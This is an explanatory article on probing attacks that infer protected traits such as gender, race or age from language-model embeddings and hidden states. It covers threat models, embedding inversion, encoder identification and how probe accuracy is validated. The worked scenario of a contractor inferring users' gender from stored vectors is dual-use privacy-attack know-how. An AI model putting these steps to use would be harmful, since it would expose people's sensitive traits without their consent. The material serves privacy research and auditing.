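# Reading protected traits from language model representations with probing classifiers

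## What is a probing attack on a language model's representations?

In a probing attack, an attacker infers something about a person from the numbers a language model computes from that person's text, without needing the text itself. The attacker trains a small classifier, called a probe, on numbers computed from other people's writing, then applies it to the numbers from the target's text. Researchers commonly use the same kind of classifier to study what language models learn about grammar and meaning.

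Suppose a firm runs a customer-support chat and deletes users' messages after thirty days, as it promised. Before deleting a message, it uses a language model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the whole message, so that it can still group complaints by subject once the text is gone. It sends the embeddings, labelled with account numbers but not names, to a contractor that analyses trends. The contractor knows the gender of a hundred of these users, fifty women and fifty men, from a survey they once answered. It trains a classifier on their embeddings and runs it on the rest. The contractor can now guess the gender of every user, usually better than chance, without having received any of their messages.

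The case is invented, but firms do store vectors this way. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, discards customers' code after computing embeddings from it and keeps what it calls "one-way" vectors, according to its *privacy and data governance* page. But Willison (2025) quotes a caveat from Cursor's security documentation that an intruder in the database could "definitely" learn things about customers' code. Notion stores customers' Slack messages as embeddings in specialised databases, according to its *Data retention policy*. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, argue that because embeddings are long lists of numbers that no human can read, people take them to be private and pass them to outside service providers.

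### From a message to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using other tokens' vectors, so the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether "river" appears nearby. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In models that generate text, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text.

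Storing a vector for every token takes a lot of space, so firms usually want a single vector for each text, called an embedding. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes the two common ways to get one from a model's hidden states. One keeps only the last token's hidden state. The other averages the hidden states h₁ to h_ℓ of all ℓ tokens in the text, which gives (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_ℓ)/ℓ. Companies also sell models built only to produce embeddings. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers for a text, and Mistral's mistral-embed returns 1,024. The word "representation" covers both hidden states and embeddings.

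The probe is trained after the language model and does not change it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "woman" if the total is above zero and "man" if it is below. Training fits the weights to the labelled examples, and the probe then needs careful testing on people who were not in those examples.

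None of the 1,536 numbers is reserved for gender, but the contractor doesn't need one that is, because a weighted sum can combine faint traces of gender from hundreds of numbers. The trait also doesn't have to be relevant to the task for which the firm computed the vectors. *DP-Forward* (2023), a paper on protecting such vectors with noise, notes that sensitive attributes are often statistically unrelated to the task but still inherent in the text. For example, the style of a film review can help identify its author even if the model's only task is to classify reviews as positive or negative.

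### Attribute inference and its neighbours

The contractor's attack is called attribute inference, which means predicting a trait of a person that the attacker was not given. Privacy researchers study several other attacks on language models that are easy to confuse with it.

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can be damaging in itself if the model was trained on health records. Training-data extraction makes a model reproduce passages it has memorised. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) gives the example of a prompt such as "Their email address is…" that brings out a real address. Reconstruction, or inversion, turns a vector back into the words it came from.

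These terms are not always used consistently. Smith and colleagues define attribute inference as deducing sensitive aspects of the training data, but the people in the support-chat case may have had nothing to do with training the model. They wrote messages that the model later processed. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) formally defines a version without vectors, in which the attacker pastes the user's text into a prompt and asks a language model for the writer's age, location or gender. Both this attack and probing succeed when the guess matches the true trait, but a probing attacker does not have the text.

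### What the attacker holds and lacks

In security research, a threat model is a list of an attacker's resources and aims. In Song and Raghunathan's threat model for attribute inference, the attacker has the targets' vectors, a sample of other people's texts labeled with the trait, and some access to the model. That access may be "white-box", meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, or "black-box", meaning the attacker can only submit a text and get its vector back. The attacker does not have the targets' texts or know their traits.

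Their labelled sample is small, between ten and fifty examples per class, because they reason that with plenty of labels the attack would be ordinary supervised learning, not an adversarial attack. This makes the test demanding but not always realistic. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, study vectors from a system that summarises hospital notes. They observe that hospitals routinely record demographic details as structured fields, so an insider could have thousands of labels. They train their own probes on 20,000 examples.

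The labelled vectors must come from the same model as the targets' vectors, because the same position in two models' vectors generally represents unrelated things. The contractor already has such vectors, since the survey respondents are in the file. An outsider would have to gather texts by people of known gender and embed them with the same model. If the model is commercial, embedding the texts requires an account and a small fee. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) therefore assumes that the attacker can query the model.

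Keeping the model's name secret gives limited protection. Beková and Alves tried to identify an unknown encoder from its vectors alone. For each candidate model that produces vectors of the right length, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on that model's embeddings of outside texts. Then they measured how well each autoencoder rebuilt the leaked vectors. The one trained on the true encoder's output consistently did best, for both film and book descriptions. The experiment covered six encoders, three for each vector length, so it shows that an attacker can pick a model out of a short list. It did not test whether this still works if the firm scrambles its vectors first.

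Some attackers don't need labelled examples of people. In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu, Shao and colleagues describe a method that embeds each candidate value of the trait as its own text and picks the value whose embedding is closest in direction to the target's. One practical problem they encountered is that an embedding service may refuse inputs as short as a single word.

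A probing attack does not require a break-in. Liu and colleagues consider service providers, analysts and auditors who are allowed to handle stored vectors but not to read the documents the vectors were computed from.

### Why a vector holds no more than its text

Let T be the writer's gender, S the message and R the vector. The model computes R from S and from nothing else about the writer, so the contractor's success must come from information about T that was already in S. Anyone who has the message and the model can compute R too, and can make any guess that R allows.

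Information theory has an exact form of this, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information between trait and vector is I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the trait before anyone looks at the vector, in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The inequality is

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).

If half of the users are women, gender has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose a perfect reader of the messages could remove 0.3 bits of it on average. Then no vector computed from the messages can remove more than 0.3 bits on average, regardless of the model or probe.

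Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to criticize their field's habit of probing models for grammar as though the model might have added grammatical information. They also showed that if no two sentences produce the same representations, the representations contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does, because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them.

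For text-generating models, that condition has theoretical and empirical support. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different last-token hidden states. Their proof relies on the smoothness of the model's arithmetic. The parameter settings that would give two particular prompts the same hidden state form a set of zero volume. Random initialisation misses that set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the model onto it. They also tested some five billion pairs of prompts and found none that shared a hidden state.

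They also recovered input text from hidden states. The first token's hidden state depends only on that token, so their algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. On GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, taking about 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the hidden states of all positions at some layer. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for later work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the input as uniquely determined but hard to compute.

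So far, attackers can only partly recover text from a single embedding. Elaasar and Lopes trained a reconstruction model on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and recovered 47.4% of 800 short health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces, and 24.5% of general instructions. The inputs were only 60 to 80 characters long, and a page of text would be much harder to reconstruct from 1,536 numbers.

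A probe can be useful even if the vector adds no information, because the inequality limits only the best possible guess, and an attacker with a hundred labels won't reach that limit. Pimentel and colleagues distinguish how much information a representation contains from how easy it is to extract, and concede that they have no good measure of ease. Ease matters a great deal in practice. Song and Raghunathan had only ten to fifty labelled sentences per author to tell hundreds of authors apart, and one family of embeddings did 1.5 to 3 times as well as established methods of style analysis. The language model had already learned from huge amounts of other text what a classifier starting from raw words would have to learn from those few sentences.

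The "text" in the argument is everything the model read. Liu and colleagues examine vectors from a prompt that contains instructions and hospital notes, and they took care to exclude the patient's recorded race. If the support firm's software puts a line from the user's profile before each message, the vector can encode that line too.

Someone who has the messages doesn't need the vectors, because they can infer traits by reading the text or having a machine read it. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 inferred personal attributes from Reddit users' posts with 84.6% accuracy. A probing attack is useful when the attacker can get the vectors but not the text, as when a firm deletes messages and keeps their embeddings. Deleting the messages removes the easier way to learn about users, but the embeddings still allow a harder one and are often stored in a system with looser controls.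 This doesn't settle whether the law would still treat the file as anonymous.

### Which traits, and why anyone minds

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as gender, race, age or a dialect tied to them, that law or policy protects from being exposed or used. Liu and colleagues use race as their example and say that language, insurance status and signs of social position raise similar concerns in hospitals. The mathematics of the attack is the same for any attribute, protected or not. *DP-Forward*, for example, uses film genre as its "sensitive" attribute.

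The probe learns to predict a recorded label. Liu and colleagues emphasize this for race, which in their data is an administrative entry that is sometimes incomplete or wrong. Their probe predicts that entry from its traces in the notes. The contractor's probe likewise predicts which box a user would have ticked in the survey.

A message can reveal a user's trait in several ways. The user may state it ("as a woman, I found your agent's tone insulting") or imply it, for example by asking whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy. The trait may also correlate with the user's choice of small words or sentence structure without the user being aware of it. *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2022) cites a 2002 study by Koppel that predicted an author's gender with about 80% accuracy from simple features of vocabulary and syntax, long before large language models. At that rate,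 about one writer in five gets the wrong label, and those writers may have as much reason to resent having a label on file as the ones labeled correctly.

Deleting "as a woman" from a text leaves implications and style that can still reveal the writer's gender. Beková and Alves tested a similar problem, though they tried to hide the identity of a film rather than a trait of a writer. They had a language model rewrite plot descriptions without titles, actors' names or other identifiers. An attacker then ranked guesses at the film, and the score was the average of 1 divided by the position of the right film, so 1 is perfect. After the rewriting, the score of an attacker who had only a list of titles dropped to between 0.06 and 0.17. An attacker who had separately written plot descriptions still scored 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.61 to 0.82 before the rewriting.

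People object to this for two reasons, which call for different evidence. The privacy objection is that someone learns the trait, so it applies to the contractor as soon as the guesses exist, even if nobody uses them. The fairness objection is that a decision uses the trait. Suppose the support firm feeds its embeddings to a program that decides which complaints to answer first, and the program gives priority to a writing style more common among men. Women would then wait longer on average, even though nobody had learned anyone's gender.

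A successful probe is direct evidence for the first objection, about privacy, because recovering the trait is itself a breach. For the second, about unequal treatment, it shows only that the trait was available for the program to use. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that a probe that recovers race from their hospital system's vectors does not establish that race influences the summaries. To find out whether the support program disadvantages women, the firm would have to compare waiting times for women and men. That requires knowing users' gender, which the firm should not know according to the privacy objection.

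## How is a trait read out of a vector, and how is the result checked?

The contractor in the support-chat case has to fit a probe to the hundred users who answered the survey, estimate how often it will be right about everyone else, and then run it on them. Fitting the probe takes seconds on a laptop, but estimating its accuracy is hard because a probe can score well for reasons that don't hold for new people.

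### Fitting the probe

The contractor uses whatever vectors the firm stored, but an attacker who has the model itself can choose the layer and the way of reducing a text's hidden states to one vector. No rule gives the best layer in advance, so researchers usually try them all. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated language, is typical. It used 2,068 texts to fit a separate probe at each of the 29 layers of hidden states in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model whose hidden states are 3,072 numbers wide. The fifth layer was best for telling apart two gender-associated writing styles, with 98.8% accuracy. The best probe for the gender of the name signed at the end of the text reached 71.7%. Picking the best of 29 layers slightly overstates a probe's accuracy, since part of its lead is luck. A careful tester picks the layer using some people's texts and measures accuracy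 on other people's.

To reduce each hospital prompt to one vector, Liu and colleagues tested both the last token's state and the mean of all the tokens' states. In a 500-token message, the state of one revealing word makes up only 1/500 of the mean, though later tokens' states may also carry traces of the word. The last token's state holds information about the word in usable form only if the model carried it forward to the end.

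The attacker then standardises the vectors: from each number it subtracts the average over the training examples, and it divides the result by the standard deviation, so that no number dominates merely because its values are large. Call the result r, with d numbers. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, estimates the probability that the writer is a woman as

p = σ(w·r + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

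Here w·r = w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d is the weighted sum and b is the constant. The function σ squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1, and p is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. Training chooses the weights that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where n is the number of examples and yᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The part in brackets penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the probe gives a woman p = 0.9, the loss for her is 0.11; if it gives a man p = 0.9, the loss is 2.30. The last term keeps the weights small. For a trait with several values, the probe has one set of weights per value and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, as Liu and colleagues did with five categories of race.

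The last term matters because the contractor has a hundred users and a thousand numbers for each. With more numbers than people, a weighted sum can almost always separate the women from the men perfectly. It could fit the labels just as well if the contractor replaced the survey answers with coin flips, so accuracy on the people used for training is not evidence that the vectors encode gender.

With so few labels, the contractor can't set many aside for testing. It can instead divide the hundred users into five groups of twenty, train a probe on four groups, test it on the fifth, and rotate until every user has been tested with a probe that wasn't trained on that user's label. If 70 of the 100 predictions are right, the margin of error is still about nine percentage points.

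### Why a weighted sum often suffices

A linear probe succeeds if the two groups' vectors differ, on average, along some direction. There are many directions to try in a thousand dimensions. A language model also predicts the next word from weighted sums of its final hidden states, so useful information tends to end up in a form that can be read with a weighted sum.

A linear probe can fail if the trait shows only in combinations of numbers. Suppose that two numbers have the same sign in women's vectors and opposite signs in men's. Each number alone has the same average in both groups, and no weighted sum of the two does better than chance. A small neural network, often called a multi-layer perceptron, can learn the pattern. It first computes weighted sums W₁r, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results.

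Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared linear and neural network probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The linear probe got 97.2% at labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, and the network got 97.3%. The network was better at working out which word each word depends on in the sentence, with 92.3% against 89.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. For this reason, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains both kinds at every layer of newer models and treats a gap between them as a sign that the information is present in a non-linear form.

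The more powerful probe needs more labeled examples. A linear probe on the contractor's vectors has about 1,000 weights to fit, while a network with a hundred intermediate sums has about 100,000, and the contractor has labels for only a hundred users.

### What an accuracy figure is worth

Suppose the contractor looks for members of a religious minority that makes up 5% of the firm's 10,000 users. Its probe is 90% sensitive, so it flags 450 of the 500 members, and 90% specific, so it clears 90% of everyone else. But 10% of the other 9,500 users is 950 people, and the probe flags them as well. Of 1,400 flagged users, 450 are members, which is 32%. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share π of people who have the trait, the fraction of positive calls that are right is

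sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

The probe is right about 90% of users, whereas always answering "not a member" would be right about 95%, and it leaves 950 people with a false label on file. The contractor still learns a good deal from it. A flagged user is more than six times as likely as the average user to be a member, and an unflagged user's chance drops to about 0.6%. The contractor could also flag only the highest-scoring users and be right more often about a smaller group.

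Many studies test on equal numbers from each group, as Liu and colleagues did, so chance for their five categories is 20%. This makes results easy to read, but the share of positive calls that are correct depends on the group proportions. In a balanced two-group test, the same 90/90 probe would be right in 90% of its positive calls. Anyone applying a published figure to a real population has to adjust for the real proportions. AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, doesn't depend on the proportions, which is one reason researchers like it, but it doesn't give the number of people wrongly flagged.

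Errors on single messages look reassuring until the attacker has many messages from the same person. Suppose a probe guesses gender correctly for 60% of messages, and the contractor takes a majority vote over 101 messages from one user. If the errors were independent, the vote would be right with probability

Σ C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 51 to 101, which is about 0.98.

The probe's errors on one user's messages aren't actually independent, because the same person wrote them all. Suppose the probe is right on 75% of messages from seven users in ten, and on only 25% of messages from the other three, who write more like the other gender. The average is still 60%. The vote gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second wrong, so it is about 70% accurate, and ten thousand messages per person would not improve it. With more messages, the contractor can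 measure more precisely how a user writes, but that doesn't change whether the user's way of writing matches their gender.

### The guess to beat

Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what to compare that score with. The minimum comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score from always guessing the most common group. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, had the Kimi K2.6 model guess people's traits from 7,481 real conversations with chatbots. Its ethnicity guesses scored 68.4 out of 100, below the baseline of 73.2. Its gender guesses scored 58.6, above the baseline of 49.8.

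A constant guess is a weak baseline under some measures. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, embedded over a million Reddit comments and predicted the commenters' traits with logistic regression and decision trees. They report improvement over a constant guess in macro F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, averaged over the classes. Gender had the largest average improvement, 0.25. With two evenly split classes, a constant guess has a macro F1 of 0.33, so an improvement of 0.25 means a score of about 0.58. A coin flip would score 0.50, an improvement of 0.17.

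For age, the equivalent baseline is to guess the training set's median. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tests an attacker who gets numbers from a model's running internal state but no text. Over 300 synthetic authors, the attacker's age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, against 11.30 for guessing the median. They fell within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the median. The researchers tested nine traits and corrected their significance tests for all nine, because with enough traits, one will look predictable by chance.

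### Testing on strangers

Suppose each of the contractor's hundred users has sent fifty messages, and the contractor shuffles all 5,000 before dividing them into training and test sets. If one man writes repeatedly about his broken espresso machine, the probe can learn to associate espresso machines with men, then classify his test messages correctly only because his other messages were in the training set. An author-disjoint split, in which nobody contributes messages to both sets, prevents this. Neplenbroek and colleagues kept each participant's conversations together, and Liu and colleagues kept each patient's notes together. Agarwalla and Sayer describe in detail how they balanced their classes, but their paper doesn't mention separating authors, so some of their modest improvement may come from recognising frequent commenters.

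The split also changes the margin of error. If the trait belongs to the person, five thousand messages from a hundred people give only a hundred independent cases.

Different people from the same source may still be too similar. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, examined conversations in which two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. A classifier that saw only words and fragments of words was 92 to 98% accurate when training and test data mixed both models' conversations. When Garg trained it on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama-2-Chat ones, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90%, so part of what it had learned was specific to how one model plays these users. Barrett and colleagues raised a similar objection to an influential 2018 experiment by Elazar and Goldberg on hiding traits. The contractor faces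 a similar problem, because people who answer surveys may write differently from those who don't.

### The words alone

Garg's word-based classifier is a bag-of-words baseline, which represents a text by how often each word, pair of words and short run of letters occurs, without using a language model. Garg built it to re-examine probes that Chen and colleagues published in 2024. Those probes predicted a user's traits from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, and Chen and colleagues took their accuracy as evidence that the model builds a picture of its user. The baseline matched the probe on age, at 98%. It scored 92% on gender (94% for the probe), 97% on education (96% for the probe) and 96% on social class (97% for the probe). All four probe results lay within the baseline's margin of error.

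The invented users were written to show their traits in what they said, and real people show theirs less clearly. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on the last-token states of two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using conversations written by people who had reported their own traits. The probes generally beat the majority baseline in some of the later layers, but the best macro F1 scores were around 0.40 when the probe had to choose among all groups, and around 0.70 with two groups of equal size.

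Garg proposes putting every probe score on a scale between a floor, which is what simple features of the text already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full text allows:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A U of 0 means the probe did no better than the simple features. If the floor is 0.97, only 0.03 separates it from a perfect score, so small errors change U a lot. For the role-played users, Garg therefore compares the raw scores instead.

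Probes sometimes do outperform a bag-of-words baseline. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* tested whether hidden states distinguish prompts that mention someone's demographic group as an administrative detail from prompts that subtly make it relevant to a decision. On prompts from a different generator than the one used for the training set, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the bag of words. Off-the-shelf sentence embeddings scored 0.71 to 0.72, so in this test the choice of vector mattered more than the choice between a vector and plain words.

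Researchers can also delete obvious clues from the text. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a story's main character is male or female from an embedding of the story. The researchers first ran the probe on the full text, where names and words like "she" should make the task easy, to confirm that it worked. They then deleted the names and a fixed list of gendered terms and ran it again, so any remaining accuracy had to come from subtler cues.

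In the contractor's case, a strong bag-of-words score is bad news for the users because it means the wording of their messages reveals the trait. If the probe on the embeddings scores as well, the embeddings have kept that information. The contractor can't run the baseline because it doesn't have the messages, but the firm can run it before sending the file.

### Did the probe do the work?

Hewitt and Liang raised another concern, that a powerful probe might learn the task itself and need little help from the representation. To measure this, they introduced control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog", for example, might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus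 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 intermediate sums | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 intermediate sums | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network predicted meaningless labels almost as accurately as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Making the network a hundred times smaller barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such networks, switches off random parts of them during training, but it didn't reliably help.

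Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to properties of whole sentences, and extending them to a person's gender is a further step. A control task for people would give each user a random label and attach it to all of that user's messages. A probe that predicts these labels better than chance on new messages from the same users is recognising the users. No probe can do this on an author-disjoint split, where no test user appears in the training data, so the split serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control.

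A subtler control from recent work would suit the contractor well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The contractor could shuffle gender labels among users who complain about the same product in the same way. If the real probe still scored higher than the control, the difference would come from something other than the product.

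### Counting the effort

Accuracy also doesn't show how many labels a probe needed, which matters to an attacker who has only a hundred. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by imagining that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the true label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is one bit at p = 0.5, 0.32 bits at 0.8, and 3.3 bits at 0.1, so a confidently wrong prediction takes more bits than using no probe.

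In their "online" version, Alice sends a first small batch of t₁ labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that batch, Alice uses it to send the next batch, both retrain on everything so far, and so on through S batches that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations), summed over i from 1 to S − 1,

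where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples makes all the later batches cheap. The contractor's hundred survey answers would take 100 bits without a probe. If the online code needs 75, the embeddings have made the answers easier to guess, and the comparison already charges for the labels spent on learning.

Voita and Titov measured description length for the random part-of-speech labels. On ELMo's lowest layer, a large network was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was 302,000 bits long for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones, so the random task was much harder to learn. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, and description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

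### How strong should the probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that probes should be simple. If the aim is to find out how much information the representation R has about a label T, the best available probe gives the best estimate, because any probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

Here H_q(T|R) is the probe's average loss in bits, measured on data outside its training set. If there is one bit of uncertainty about gender and a probe's average loss on new users is 0.8 bits, the embedding holds at least 0.2 bits of information about gender. A probe with a lower loss raises this bound. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language, and point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights.

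*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a result that complicates the use of selectivity. Its probe works by prompting the model, and other tests had suggested that the probe itself contributed little, yet it scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. The researchers conclude that the reasoning behind control tasks should be reexamined, especially the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

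The dispute is easier to settle for an attacker. A scientist who wants to know what ELMo has learned about grammar should worry that the probe did the learning itself, but the contractor only needs accurate guesses about strangers. An audit on behalf of the users should therefore include the strongest probe that the attacker could plausibly train. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested a two-layer network alongside logistic regression. Even then, a low score shows only that this probe failed with these labels, because a probe's accuracy is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

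### Recoverable, represented, used

Three different claims can follow a successful probe, and they need different evidence.

A trait is recoverable if someone with the vectors can predict it better than someone without them. Researchers can settle this for the population they test by comparing the classifier's accuracy on new people with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

To show that a model has computed a representation of a trait, a probe must predict the trait better than the words alone do. The probe for demographic framing did this, but the probes for role-played users did not. The result must also be compared with one from an untrained model, because Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal even from models with random weights. This is a serious problem for a theory of what language models learn, but a firm that exports vectors from a random model still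 leaks any trait a probe can read from them.

A probe's score can't show that a model uses a trait, because that is a claim about cause and effect. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on examples that all had the same value of some property, so that the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' representations. Researchers can test whether a model uses a trait by changing something and observing the output. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the starting salaries that Gemma recommended to pairs of people, and found that conversation topic affected the recommendations but demographic group had little additional effect. Among pairs who had discussed different topics, the recommendations differed by $1,678 on average if both people belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,681 if they did not.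 Among pairs who had discussed the same topic, the differences were $1,494 and $1,508, respectively.

A privacy claim depends only on whether a probe can predict the trait for new users. For example, a promise that embeddings reveal nothing about gender is false if a probe can predict new users' gender from them, even if a bag of words does equally well.

### Right for the wrong reason

A probe may also predict the trait from something correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the trait's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers linear classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible margin. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to such a classifier if it is trained long enough on separable data.

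For example, suppose each user has two numbers, the first for gendered style and the second for subject, positive for billing and negative for delivery. Two women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number alone separates the women from the men perfectly, with the closest users at distance 1 from the dividing line. But a classifier that adds the two numbers keeps everyone at least 1.41 away. Training selects the wider gap, so the probe puts as much weight on subject as on style. This is because subject happens to match gender among the users whose style is least gendered, who are the hardest to classify.

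This often suits the contractor, since a guess at gender is just as useful whether it comes from the subject of a complaint or from its style. Whether such a guess counts against the embeddings, if the contractor is allowed to know the subject anyway, is a separate question. However, the probe will fail if the correlation breaks, for example when a billing error hits everyone in the same week, and its mistakes fall on users who don't fit the pattern. To measure reliance on such correlations, Kumar and colleagues use accuracy in cases like these, where the usual link between trait and task is reversed.

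The consequences are worse for anyone trying to remove a trait, because many removal methods use a probe to choose what to remove. Kumar and colleagues tested one that repeatedly fits a probe and deletes the direction it found. They started from classifiers that didn't rely on the trait, so a good method should have left them unchanged. In two sets of tweets, one with the author's gender as the trait and one with race, task accuracy fell below 60%, where guessing gives 50%, whenever trait and task were correlated. They also tested adversarial training, which penalises a model whenever a second classifier can predict the trait. When the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the unwanted feature was negation words, the second classifier's accuracy stopped falling at about the level of the correlation. If trait and task label agree in 80% of cases, the features needed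 for the task predict the trait 80% of the time on their own, so a probe accuracy of 80% can't show whether the trait's own features are gone.

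## Do text classifiers encode traits they were never asked to learn, and can training hide them?

In 2018, several research groups trained classifiers to rate reviews or judge the mood of tweets, and found that a second classifier could guess a writer's age, gender or dialect from the vectors they produced. The groups tried to prevent this by changing how they trained the original classifiers. The models were tiny by current standards, but the experiments still shape how researchers check whether a trait can be recovered from a vector.

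### Two tasks that had nothing to do with race

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) were concerned about fairness when models make decisions based on people's writing. A lender can leave race and gender off an application form, but a model that reads applicants' writing may still detect them. Elazar and Goldberg could find no public dataset that paired such decisions with applicants' traits, so they used tweets and two harmless tasks. In the sentiment task, a model predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative. They took the labels from the tweets' emojis, then deleted the emojis. In the mention task, the model predicted whether a tweet had addressed another user, after they had deleted the user names.

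Their encoder, which turned text into a vector, was an LSTM, a standard type of network for text at the time. It read each tweet one word at a time, updating a vector of 300 numbers as it went. The final vector represented the tweet, and a small network predicted the answer from it. After training a model on its task, they froze the encoder, computed vectors for the tweets and trained an attacker to predict race from them. The attacker was a network with one hidden layer, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss.

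Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used about 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, balanced so that each racial group wrote half of the positive tweets and half of the negative ones. Race therefore didn't help predict sentiment, and random guesses at race would be right 50% of the time. A classifier trained to predict race from the sentiment model's vectors was right 64.5% of the time. With vectors from a model trained to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, it was right 71.5% of the time. The same kind of LSTM, trained to predict race directly, reached 83.9%.

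The experiment has no untrained LSTM for comparison, so it can't show how much of this leakage comes from the training.

Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, a publicly available encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suited a sentence. Its makers recommended it as a general-purpose encoder for mood and sarcasm. An attacker classifier predicted race from DeepMoji's vectors with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than the LSTM that Elazar and Goldberg had trained to predict race. They didn't find this surprising, because some emojis are much more popular with one group than another. But a firm that stored its customers' messages as DeepMoji vectors would have kept nearly all of the race signal.

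For gender and age, they repeated the mention task with tweets by 436 users, whose traits the dataset's compilers had worked out from names, photographs and LinkedIn profiles. The signal was weaker, and the attacker predicted gender with 60.1% accuracy and age with 59.4%, compared with 67.7% and 64.8% for classifiers trained directly on those traits.

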